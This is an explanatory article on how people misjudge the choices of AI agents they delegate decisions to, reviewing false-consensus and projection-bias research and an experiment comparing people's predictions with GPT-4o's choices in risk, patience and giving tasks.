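# How people project their own preferences onto AI agents that decide for them

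## Letting an AI make a choice that depends on taste

An AI agent is a program that can act for a person, such as by buying a ticket or moving money, as well as give advice. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI system trained on text that also powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who let an agent choose for them have to guess how it will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment that paid people for accurately predicting an AI's choices. The participants' guesses leaned towards what humans in general would do and towards what they themselves would do.

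Suppose Ruth and Daniel each have $10,000 in savings, and each tells the same agent to invest it. If they invested the money themselves, Ruth would put 80% into shares and sit through a bad year without much worry. Daniel would put in 20% and leave the rest in the bank, because he would lose sleep over a big loss. The agent puts 70% into shares for both of them. If shares then fall by 30%, each loses $2,100. With their own choices, Ruth would have lost $2,400 and Daniel $600.

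Ruth and Daniel are the agent's principals, the people it chooses for. Delegation means letting the agent's choice take effect for the principal, rather than only asking for its opinion. The agent's figure of seventy per cent is defensible, and a cleverer agent with better forecasts would still not find one that suits both principals, because they disagree about how much a possible loss should count against a possible gain. He and colleagues contrast such choices with classification and prediction, the older uses of machine learning, where an answer can be plainly right or wrong. Many economic choices trade a higher payoff against an earlier one, or a safer reward against a larger one, and the best choice depends on who is choosing.

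To delegate well, Daniel needs to know what the agent will do, though it doesn't strictly have to share his tastes. If he knows that it will put 70% into shares, he can keep the decision for himself or give a tighter instruction. Ruth, knowing the same thing, may well hand over the job, since 70% is close enough to her own figure and delegating saves her a weekend of reading about funds. If Daniel is wrong about what the agent will do, he may hand over money he should have kept back. In a theoretical model by He and colleagues, a person with such a mistaken belief can end up worse off than if the agent had never been on offer.

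*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a philosophical paper, leaves open whether an AI agent should be as cautious as the person it works for. It cites evidence that most people are somewhat averse to risk in most circumstances, and grants that an agent acting for them should, on the face of it, be averse to risk too. Whether that intuition is correct depends, among other things, on what risk attitudes are and on the agent's relationship with its user. Until designers settle on one answer, people cannot assume that an agent will be cautious because they are.

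### How economists measure these tastes

Ruth and Daniel differ in risk preference, which is how much expected gain a person will give up to avoid uncertainty. Time preference is how much more a person must be paid to wait longer for a reward. It matters when an agent chooses between paying off a loan and putting the money into a pension. Social preference is how much weight a person gives to what others receive. An agent needs some social preference to split a bill or answer a charity's appeal.

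Asking people how patient or generous they are produces vague answers, so economists usually watch them choose with real money. A study by He and colleagues used ten such choice problems, eight of them from Snowberg and Yariv's 2021 comparison of different groups of subjects. Payment was in tokens, with 1,000 tokens worth one dollar.

In the risk task, a participant receives 100 tokens and decides how many to wager. She has a 35% chance of getting back three times the wager and a 65% chance of losing it. Each wagered token returns 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 tokens on average, so someone who cared only about the average would wager everything. A participant who wagers 40 can expect to finish with 102 tokens instead of 105, giving up 3 tokens of expected gain for the certainty of keeping at least 60. A more tempting version starts with 200 tokens and offers a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the wager.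 Each wagered token then returns 1.25 on average, so a participant gives up more expected gain for each token she holds back.

The choice about time is between 150 tokens in 30 days and a larger number in 60 days. The participant names the smallest later payment that would make her wait. A computer then draws the later payment at random from between 150 and 400 tokens. She gets that payment if it is at least as large as the threshold she named, and the 150 tokens otherwise. Under this rule, she does best by naming her true threshold. Suppose it is 200, which means she wants a third more for waiting the extra month. If she claims 250 and the draw is 220, she gets the 150 tokens although she would rather have waited. If she claims 160 and the draw is 170, she has to wait for a payment that she doesn't think is worth it.

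The task for social preference is the dictator game, in which one participant receives 100 tokens and decides how many to give to a randomly selected stranger, who has no say. Versions with 200 and 300 tokens change only the size of the pot. In two more revealing versions, the stranger receives either two tokens or half a token for each token given. Someone who wants equal shares gives about 33 tokens when gifts double (leaving each person with about 67) and about 67 when gifts halve (leaving each with about 33). Someone who wants the largest total gives all 100 when gifts double and nothing when they halve. A selfish participant keeps everything in both versions.

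In the remaining two problems the result depends on what other people do as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, two participants each choose, once and without talking, whether to cooperate or defect:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 80 tokens each | 60 for you, 90 for the other |
| You defect | 90 for you, 60 for the other | 70 tokens each |

A player earns 10 more tokens by defecting, whatever the other person does. But if both defect, each ends with 70 tokens instead of the 80 they would have had if both had cooperated. Participants saw neutral names for the two options so that the word "cooperate" would not influence their choices.

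In "guess two-thirds of the average", everyone in a session enters a whole number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins 5,000 tokens. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. A person's number mostly reflects how far she thinks other people will carry this reasoning, so it depends more on her beliefs than on her tastes. An agent playing for her also has to estimate how far the other players will reason.

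The sums in these tasks are small. A pot of 100 tokens is worth ten cents, and the prize in the guessing game is five dollars. The tasks therefore don't show whether someone who wagers 40 of 100 tokens would be equally careful with $10,000. Their narrower use is to put a person's own choice, her prediction of the AI's choice, and the AI's actual choice on the same scale.

### Two ways of projecting

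In the savings example, suppose the average person would put 50% into shares and the agent puts in 70% whoever it is working for. People can get the 70% wrong in two ways.

Anthropomorphic projection means expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are. A person who expects 55% makes this error, because she has noticed only a quarter of the 20-point gap between the agent and the average human. Self-projection means expecting an AI's choices to resemble one's own more than they do. Ruth's guess moves up towards her 80 and Daniel's moves down towards his 20, although the agent would do the same for either of them.

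He and colleagues put both errors into one formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

The parameter ρ is the strength of self-projection, and r is the fraction of the gap between the AI and the average human that people notice, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. Both lie between 0 and 1, and correct beliefs have ρ = 0 and r = 1. The predictions below use the invented values ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.25.

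| Belief about the agent | Ruth predicts | Daniel predicts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Anthropomorphic projection only | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Self-projection only | 79% | 61% | 70% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 55% |

With self-projection only, the average prediction is exactly right even though both individuals are wrong. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that people understand the agent well. Anthropomorphic projection shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between people. To detect both kinds of projection, an experimenter has to collect each person's own choice and their prediction of the agent's choice.

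The two errors can also partly cancel. Ruth's estimate is 15 points off with anthropomorphic projection only, but 6 points off when she also self-projects, because her own taste lies on the agent's side of the human average. Daniel's errors do not cancel. He expects 46% and gets 70%. In the bad year he expected to lose $1,380, which was already more than he would have chosen to risk, and he loses $2,100.

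### Misjudging what an AI can do

Most research on when people rely on AI studies mistakes about ability, and neither kind of projection is a mistake of that sort. In 2024 work that He and colleagues discuss, Vafa and colleagues asked people to guess how well a human or an LLM would do on one task, based on performance on another. People guessed well for humans and poorly for LLMs. Dreyfuss and Raux found the same year that people expect an LLM to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. These errors are anthropomorphic in the ordinary sense, but they concern questions that have factual answers.

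*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines beliefs about an AI's ability. Participants doing grammar, travel and image-question tasks stated how accurate they thought the AI was, then decided whether to do the next item themselves or hand it over. The rational benchmark is to delegate more the more accurate you believe the AI to be. There is no such benchmark for Daniel's savings, because he could be right that the agent knows the markets better than he does and still be badly wrong about how much of his money it will put at risk.

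Mistakes about taste are probably also harder to notice than a wrong answer to a grammar question, which people can check. If the agent takes a risk Daniel would have refused and his shares go up, he has no particular reason to find out about the risk.

### What people hand over, and what they keep

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots. One in five adults used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. People who take part in online studies of AI can be much more frequent users. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did.

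*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 Americans, and separated requests for a decision ("What should my fitness goals be?") from requests for options to choose among. Within the same person, the odds that a personal question asked for a decision rose by about 24% a year, while requests for options declined. Participants ranked asking for decisions third among their uses, but it was the most common. After seeing the analysis, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, and only 6 leaned towards wanting an AI to tell them what to do. The participants were recruited because they already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone.

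Asking an AI for a decision is still not delegation, because the person can ignore the reply. As of late 2025, people had mostly not delegated financial decisions to AI. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts written by users in the United States and India between August and October 2025. Half of the American users had discussed finance. The AI helped to shape a judgement in 58.6% of the American finance conversations, for instance by comparing products, but the user wanted it to act in only 0.3% (0.1% in India), and then almost always on exact instructions. Requests like Ruth and Daniel's, where the AI both chooses the investment and makes it, rounded to zero. The software that sorted the conversations was trained to recognise such requests almost entirely from synthetic examples, so it may have missed some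 real ones, but it is unlikely to have missed many thousands.

Chat histories from 2025 also provide little evidence about newer agents that shop or book. The consultancy EY (2026) reports that 16% of people globally had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and that 10% had let agents buy products. These figures come from a survey, and respondents may have counted any automatic reorder.

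In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what people would like to hand over to an AI. Between April and July, they asked 289 American adults, most of them familiar with AI, how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, with 31.8% of answers at "none". Answers on personal finance were divided, with 17.0% at "the entire amount" and 18.7% at "none". But the five finance tasks were chores such as cancelling subscriptions and tracking a budget, and none involved investing.

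Many respondents wanted a mixed arrangement in which, for example, the agent finds appointment times but asks before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this preference, although only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly reserved a right to review or approve. People resist more firmly when a mistake could be serious. In a YouGov poll, majorities of Americans said that, without human review, they definitely would not let AI fly their plane (65%), represent them in a legal dispute (55%) or decide whether they got a job (55%).

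In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the agent strongly predicted how much of a task respondents would hand over, even after adjustment for their general attitude to AI and their experience with it. Respondents did not have to predict what the agent would choose. A traveller can completely trust an agent to book a flight without errors and still be wrong about whether it will pick the cheap ticket with the 40-minute connection.

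## How people project their preferences onto other people

People have only recently had to guess what AI agents will choose, but for almost a century psychologists have studied the mistakes people make when guessing what others will choose. In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from other students. Later researchers found the same pattern for politics, tastes, habits and fears. Much of the argument since has been about whether this pattern is a mistake.

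### The false consensus effect

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the effect its name and reported four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. You say yes, and he then reveals that a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so the chain can use the footage in a television commercial. Students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, and afterwards gave their own choice. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%.

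The other three stories produced gaps in the same direction. So did two later studies about a request to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. In one study, 104 students only imagined being asked, while in the other, 80 students were actually asked and had to decide.

| Choice | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
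| Sign the release | 75.6% | 57.3% | 66% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 67.4% | 45.9% | 80% |
| Pay a speeding fine, not contest it | 71.8% | 51.7% | 46% |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 47.9% | 39.0% | 40% |
| Wear the board (imagined) | 61.4% | 30.4% | 52% |
| Wear the board (real) | 62.2% | 33.0% | 60% |

In the false consensus effect, people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. This can happen even when people underestimate how many others share their choice. Four in five students preferred to write a term paper alone, but those students guessed that only 67.4% of their peers would prefer this. Students who preferred group work guessed even lower, at 45.9%. Ross and colleagues give the example of a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers. He knows that few people would do the same, but he thinks it less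 odd than the rest of us do.

Students who refused to wear the board also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused (139.7 against 106.8 on a combined scale of eight traits). Students who agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

The size of the effect depended on the subject. When Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points, the difference went the expected way on 32 of them, but it was often small. It was large for political expectations and for some traits, such as shyness, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for everyday activities like watching television or playing tennis. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) offers a partial explanation, that the effect is larger when a question leaves more room for interpretation. A student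 who pictures friendly passers-by agrees to wear the board and doesn't notice that other students may be picturing their professors. Telling an AI agent to "invest this sensibly" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

The false consensus effect has held up well. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found an effect of moderate size. *The "false consensus effect"*, FORRT's catalogue entry on the 1977 paper, lists one direct replication, by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and counts it as successful. The effect also appears when people have a reason to be accurate. The social psychologist Pelham recounts that Mullen found it among television game-show contestants who stood to win large prizes for accurate estimates.

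### Whether your own choice is good evidence about others

Two groups who give different estimates of the same percentage cannot both be right, and Ross and colleagues took the difference as a sign of bias. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that people can be wrong without reasoning badly, because a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, and people who chose differently have different evidence.

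His calculation goes as follows. Suppose you have no idea what share *p* of people would sign the release, so that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to you. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. You then observe one person drawn from the population, namely yourself, and you sign. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells you to give each value of *p* a weight proportional to how likely it made that observation, which is *p* itself. The revised density is 2*p*, and the share you should now expect is

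∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

By the same reasoning, someone who refuses should expect 1/3 of people to sign. So a signer and a refuser who reason perfectly, each knowing only their own choice, will give estimates 33 percentage points apart. The average gap in the four stories was 17 points, and the gaps in the two sandwich-board studies were 31 and 29, all smaller than the 33 points from Dawes's calculation.

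But students do know something about other students, and the gap that is reasonable shrinks quickly as they learn more. If you have also seen how *k* other people chose, and *j* of them signed, the calculation gives (*j* + 2)/(*k* + 3) if you signed and (*j* + 1)/(*k* + 3) if you did not. Your own choice therefore makes a difference of 1/(*k* + 3), which is 17 points after observing three other people, as in the four stories, and about 4 after observing twenty. A gap of 30 points is reasonable only for someone who knows almost nothing about how other students behave. Stanford undergraduates probably knew more than that about each other, though few are likely to have had much experience with sandwich boards. How much they knew is unknown, because nobody measured it in the 1977 research.

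Dawes's defence also requires the person guessing to belong to the population she is guessing about, which is not obviously true when the target is an AI.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, sought a test to separate reasonable use of one's own choice from overuse. They asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire ("I like poetry", "I have no fear of spiders"), and what percentage of adults would agree with each. The questionnaire's manual supplied the true percentages. They concluded that a student had projected too much if the student's estimates minus the true percentages were higher for statements the student agreed with than for the others.

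One of their examples shows how this works. Suppose 70% of film-goers like each of actors A and B, and 30% like each of C and D. You like A, B and C. You don't know which of your preferences are in the minority, so your best guess is that all three are more popular than D. If you estimate 80% for each of the three and 20% for D, your errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10. These correlate with your likes at 0.66, which means you have projected too much. If you estimate 60% for each of the three and 40% for D, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10. The correlation is then −0.17, which means you have projected slightly too little. In both cases, you rank the actors the same way and overestimate C's popularity.

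In the experiment, the correlation between agreeing with a statement and thinking it popular averaged 0.35. The correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating its popularity averaged 0.16, which is modest but reliably above zero, so only some of the students' projection was justified. Still, their estimates would have been worse without any projection. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and that correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Students with typical views projected no more than students with unusual views, so those with unusual views overprojected most. Daniel, with his 20% in shares, would do well to treat his own tastes as a poor guide to other people's, but people with unusual preferences apparently don't know that their preferences are unusual.

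A second experiment compared how much weight people give to their own answer and to someone else's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. Each then learned the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random from a database, and estimated again. Statistically, the two answers should count equally. In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21 percentage points and the other student's answer a difference of less than 10. Conflicting answers should have cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement when the other student disagreed estimated 59%, and those who disagreed when the other student agreed estimated 47%. The students readily assumed that the other student's estimate would lean towards that student's own answer.

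In a third experiment, Krueger and Clement found bias even among people who knew that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer. By the formula above, a person's own answer should then be worth about 4 points.

Economists' results are more mixed. Engelmann and Strobel reported in 2000 that the false consensus effect disappeared when they gave participants representative information about other people's choices and paid them for accuracy. In 2012 they attributed this to the artificial setting, in which participants could get strong evidence about others without effort. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) review both papers and a 2021 experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, in which the effect survived although participants received information about a particular person's preferences or about the whole distribution. Together, the experiments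 suggest that people can use evidence about others when someone shows it to them, but don't reliably give it enough weight.

### Projecting a passing state

Dawes's argument is hard to rule out when people's tastes are fixed, because a person's own taste is then always legitimate evidence about other people's tastes. The argument is easier to test when tastes change. For example, someone who has just run five miles is thirsty, but her thirst is not evidence of how thirsty anyone else is.

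Economists first worked this out for predictions about oneself. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their model uses *u*(*c*, *s*) for the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from consuming *c* when she is in state *s*, where the state might be hunger, habit or mood. A person now in state *s′* predicts that her utility in a future state *s* will be

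predicted utility = (1 − α) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + α × *u*(*c*, *s′*)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of projection bias. At α = 0 a person correctly predicts how she will feel tomorrow, and at α = 1 she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

A hungry woman at the supermarket sees a ready-made lasagne for $4. It would be worth $8 to her if she could eat it now, but she will eat it tomorrow after a large lunch, when it will be worth $3. With α = 0.4, she predicts a value of 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $8 = $5, so she buys it. She correctly predicts that she will want it less tomorrow, but she underestimates how much less and pays $1 more than it will be worth to her.

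Read and van Leeuwen ran something close to this experiment in 1998. They asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry on delivery, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who were full and expected to be full, 26% did. The figures fell in between for hungry workers who expected to be full (42%) and full workers who expected to be hungry (56%). If we treat these percentages as utilities, which is a rough approximation, α is 0.31 for the hungry workers and 0.42 for the full ones.

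There is evidence from real purchases too. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. The weather on the day you order a winter coat has little to do with how much you will use it, but if a freezing day makes you overrate the coat, you are more likely to return it. They estimate that when the temperature on the order date is 30°F lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95%, a small effect for a large change in temperature. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which uses more than forty million vehicle transactions, reports that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depend heavily on the weather on the day of purchase.

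Weather may also simply remind people of things they need. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds that air conditioners sell better on hot days, and that models of memory and attention can account for how shoppers search and buy. The catalogue returns are harder to explain this way, because a reminder of a real need would not give people a reason to return the coat.

The same formula also fits guesses about other people well. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants and not to others. Owners wanted $6.37 on average to sell their mug, while non-owners would pay $1.85 for one. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups adjusted in the right direction, but only a little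 more than half the distance from their own price to the other group's. Putting the prices into the formula gives an α of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for non-owners.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch designed an experiment to test whether this kind of projection is a mistake. They recruited 1,566 people online to do a dull job, counting how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds per round. "Workers" did either 5 or 20 rounds, then said how many more they would do for a bonus. Fresh workers, who had done 5 rounds, offered 10.6 more per dollar, while tired workers, who had done 20, offered 6.8. The bonus was $2 for fresh workers and $3 for tired ones, which alone would explain only part of the drop. Separate "predictors" did the same job and guessed the workers' average answer, earning 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of it.

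| First guess (rounds per dollar) | Guess | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh predictors about fresh workers | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Fresh predictors about tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired predictors about fresh workers | 8.4 | 10.6 |

Tired predictors were also accurate about tired workers, guessing 6.7 on average. People therefore judged others well only when they were in the same state. The overestimate of 50% in the second row reflects both projection and inexperience, since fresh predictors did not know how tedious the job would become. The underestimate of 21% in the third row is cleaner evidence of projection, because tired predictors had been fresh themselves about 20 minutes earlier.

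The most telling result comes from predictors who guessed about fresh workers twice. Their first guesses, made when they were fresh themselves, were right on average. After 15 more rounds, they lowered those guesses by about 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by 26%. They had learned nothing new about fresh workers. A predictor following Dawes's logic would have consulted her memory of how she felt after five rounds, which the experimenters had told her in advance she would need. The exception was predictors who had first guessed too high about tired workers. They did not then underestimate fresh ones, and the experimenters suspect that the first guess raised the second.

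The experimenters estimate that people give their own current willingness to work a weight of 0.23 when they predict other people's, or 0.41 if the job grows more unpleasant with each extra round. This weight plays nearly the same role as ρ in the formula for predictions of an AI's choices, but the experimenters varied fatigue, whereas Ruth's liking for shares is a lasting trait. Projecting a lasting trait could be partly reasonable in a way that projecting tiredness is not.

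People also predicted their own preferences somewhat better than those of others. When fresh workers predicted their own willingness after 20 rounds, they overestimated it by about 30%.

### Risk

Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, found that people expect others to take more risk than they would themselves. They asked 99 students at the University of Chicago to choose between a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from $400 to $1,600, and to predict what another American student would choose. The students were mostly averse to risk but predicted that the other student would be less cautious, whereas simple projection would have led them to expect the same level of caution. They predicted more risk-taking by the other student for losses as well as gains.

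In a second study, the researchers approached 159 students at lunch in a dining hall. Some students predicted the choices of students across the country, and some predicted the choices of students on their own campus. Others had to look at the person sitting nearest and predict that person's choices. The difference between students' own choices and their predictions was just as large for the campus as for the country, which counts against the idea that they were relying on an image of adventurous Americans. The difference vanished when they predicted for the person sitting nearest. In a third study, the researchers offered $50 for a perfect set of predictions, and the pattern held.

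Hsee and Weber explain this by way of feelings. A risky choice of your own comes with dread or excitement, and you can imagine these in a person you are looking at, but less easily in "the average student". For an abstract target you fall back on what someone without such feelings would do, which is to be risk-neutral, meaning that she goes by the average payoff alone. In symbols,

predicted risk preference = *w* × own risk preference + (1 − *w*) × risk neutrality

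where *w* is larger for a vivid target. Suppose you would take $600 for sure in place of the coin flip for $2,000. A risk-neutral person would hold out for $1,000. With *w* = 0.6 you would guess that a stranger's price is 0.6 × $600 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $760.

The three studies show only that people expect others to be more risk-seeking than themselves. Since nearly everyone in them was risk-averse, the studies can't distinguish this from expecting others to be closer to neutral. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* tests the difference with four further studies. Where people are risk-seeking, they expect others to be risk-seeking too, but substantially less so, which supports the idea that people expect others to be closer to neutral. However, Sun et al. (2018) call the findings on predicting others' decisions "rather inconsistent". The order of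 the questions may be one reason. According to *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes*, people who have just made their own choices predict less risk aversion in others.

People's own tastes still influence their predictions. In the dining-hall study, students who took more risks also predicted more risk-taking, with a correlation of 0.37 for gains and 0.70 for losses when the target was abstract. The predictions as a group shifted towards risk neutrality but kept much of the order of the students' own preferences. If people treat an AI agent as an abstract target, Daniel should expect it to take more risks than he would, but fewer than Ruth expects.

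### Patience and generosity

Researchers have paid less attention to how people predict others' time preferences. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, noted that several studies had found people naive about their own present bias (the tendency to give in to immediate rewards), but that beliefs about other people's present bias remained unexplored. In a classroom survey, she found that students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but considerably more accurate about their classmates. This is close to the opposite of projection, because students who projected their beliefs about themselves would expect their classmates to be prompt too.

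Her result concerns self-control, but someone can be patient or impatient without having trouble sticking to a plan. The 2021 experiment by Ambuehl and co-authors is closer to the savings problem because its participants decided which options other people could have when choosing between earlier and later payments. The participants also predicted what those people would choose, and their predictions showed a strong false consensus effect. One experiment on other people's patience and one on their self-control provide limited evidence, and they measure different things.

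There is more evidence that people project their social preferences, but much of it comes from experiments designed mainly to study something else. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch list half a dozen experiments on trust, guilt and solidarity in which people seemed to project their own social preferences or beliefs. In one, by Selten and Ockenfels in 1998, participants decided how much they would give to the losers of a lottery if they won, and those who would give more tended to expect others to give more. Kelley and Stahelski had drawn attention to egocentric perceptions in the prisoner's dilemma as early as 1970.

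In games of this kind, unlike in coin flips, a player's belief can serve as an excuse. Someone who has just defected feels better if she thinks her partner was going to defect too. Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that the wording of the question mattered. Under one framing, participants showed a consensus bias, believing others to be similar to themselves. When they thought about the particular person they were matched with, they fitted their belief to what they had already done. Both processes make predictions correlate with choices, but only the first is projection. A dictator game, in which the other person has no say, leaves less room for such excuses, though a participant who keeps all the money may still like to think that most people would do the same.

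### Guessing what God thinks

In all of these experiments the target was another human being, so people's own choices were at least some evidence of what the target would choose. Nicholas Epley and colleagues studied a target for which that justification does not hold, God, in a 2009 paper, *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs*. They asked religious people, mostly Americans, for their own views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and for their estimates of the views of God, the average American and public figures such as Bill Gates. People's own views correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other humans.

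A correlation like this could also arise because believers try to bring their opinions into line with what they take God's to be. Epley and colleagues therefore tested whether changing people's opinions would also change their estimates of God's. In one experiment participants read arguments meant to change their views on affirmative action, and in another they wrote and delivered a speech for or against the death penalty. As their own positions shifted, so did their estimates of God's position, but their estimates of other people's positions did not shift in the same way. In a brain-scanning study, thinking about one's own beliefs produced activity more similar to that for thinking about God's beliefs than to that for thinking about another person's.

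One likely reason is that people know something about the average American's views from polls, news and neighbours, but have much less evidence to constrain their guesses about God's. People still projected their views onto God, even though God is not human, and that difference may have left more room for projection. The studies show that these guesses follow people's own opinions, but not how wrong the guesses are, because nobody can check what God thinks.

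## An experiment on predicting an AI's choices

A guess about an AI agent is easier to check than a guess about God, because researchers can ask the agent the same question as often as they like. He and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading LLMs in January 2025. They compared its choices in the ten token problems described earlier with the choices 300 Americans expected it to make.

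### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All lived in the United States, had completed at least ten earlier studies on Prolific and had an approval rate of at least 95%. On average, they used generative AI two days a week. They spent about 13 minutes on the experiment and earned $4.15, including a fixed fee of $2.70.

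In the first part, participants made nine choices for themselves with real money at stake. In the second, they learned that the researchers had asked an AI chatbot to answer the same questions on a user's behalf, and they predicted its average answers. They made ten predictions because the second part added a dictator game with a pot of 200 tokens. Participants had not played this version themselves, so they could not predict the AI's gift just by repeating a choice they remembered.

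A prediction within 10% of the AI's average earned 100 tokens. In the 100-token dictator game, the AI gave away 48.9 tokens on average, so any whole number from 45 to 53 earned the bonus. In one of the wagers its average was 11.8, so only 11 and 12 were close enough. A participant does best by naming the answer she thinks is most likely, which isn't always her average expectation. If she thinks the AI will probably give half but might give nothing, she should say 50. The rewards were also small, as ten correct predictions would have added one dollar.

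Before predicting, participants read the standing instructions that the researchers had given the model. The researchers described it as "a powerful decision-making agent and a helpful assistant", told it the value of a token, and said that the user was busy and needed an answer in exactly the requested format. They then asked the question in almost the same words that participants had seen and told the model to reply with only a number. They gave it no information about the user's age, savings or tastes, so it could not adapt its choice to anyone, and all 300 participants were trying to predict the same number.

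He and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's average choice from the probabilities of its possible answers, so they did not need to collect thousands of replies. An LLM writes a reply piece by piece, calculating how probable every possible continuation is at each step. OpenAI lets researchers see the 20 most probable ones. Since the reply had to be a bare number, the first piece was the whole answer, and the researchers could multiply each number by its probability and add up the results. For example, if the model would answer 50 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, its average choice is 49. The 20 visible answers covered 99.6% of the probability on average. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, they recorded the probability of the letter that stood for cooperating.

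With this method, the model had to answer immediately, whereas many agents now work through a problem before they act. The average also doesn't describe the outcome for any single user. GPT-4o's cooperation rate of 10% means that about one user in ten would have had an agent that cooperated, and the other nine an agent that defected.

He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, sample size and main calculations before collecting any data, in a pre-registration dated 30 January 2025, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). They predicted that the average guess about the AI's choice would be closer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual average, and that guesses would rise with people's own choices. They also committed to dropping any task from the first comparison if the AI's average was within 0.1 standard deviations of the human average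 (the standard deviation measures how widely individual choices spread). With so small a gap, noise would determine which average the guesses were closer to. GPT-4o's averages were far enough from the human ones to keep all nine tasks, but the rule matters for the other models the researchers tried.

### What people chose, what they expected and what GPT-4o did

The first three columns of numbers show averages in tokens, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they show the percentage who cooperated, the percentage predicted and GPT-4o's probability of cooperating. The last column is relative prediction accuracy, or RPA, which the next paragraphs explain.

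| Task | Own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 (35% chance of 3 times the wager) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 |
| Wager from 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times the wager) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 |
| Smallest later payment worth waiting for, instead of 150 | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 |
| Gift from 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 |
| Gift from 200 | not asked | 62.3 | 95.8 | – |
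| Gift from 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.161 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 |
| Gift from 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.170 |
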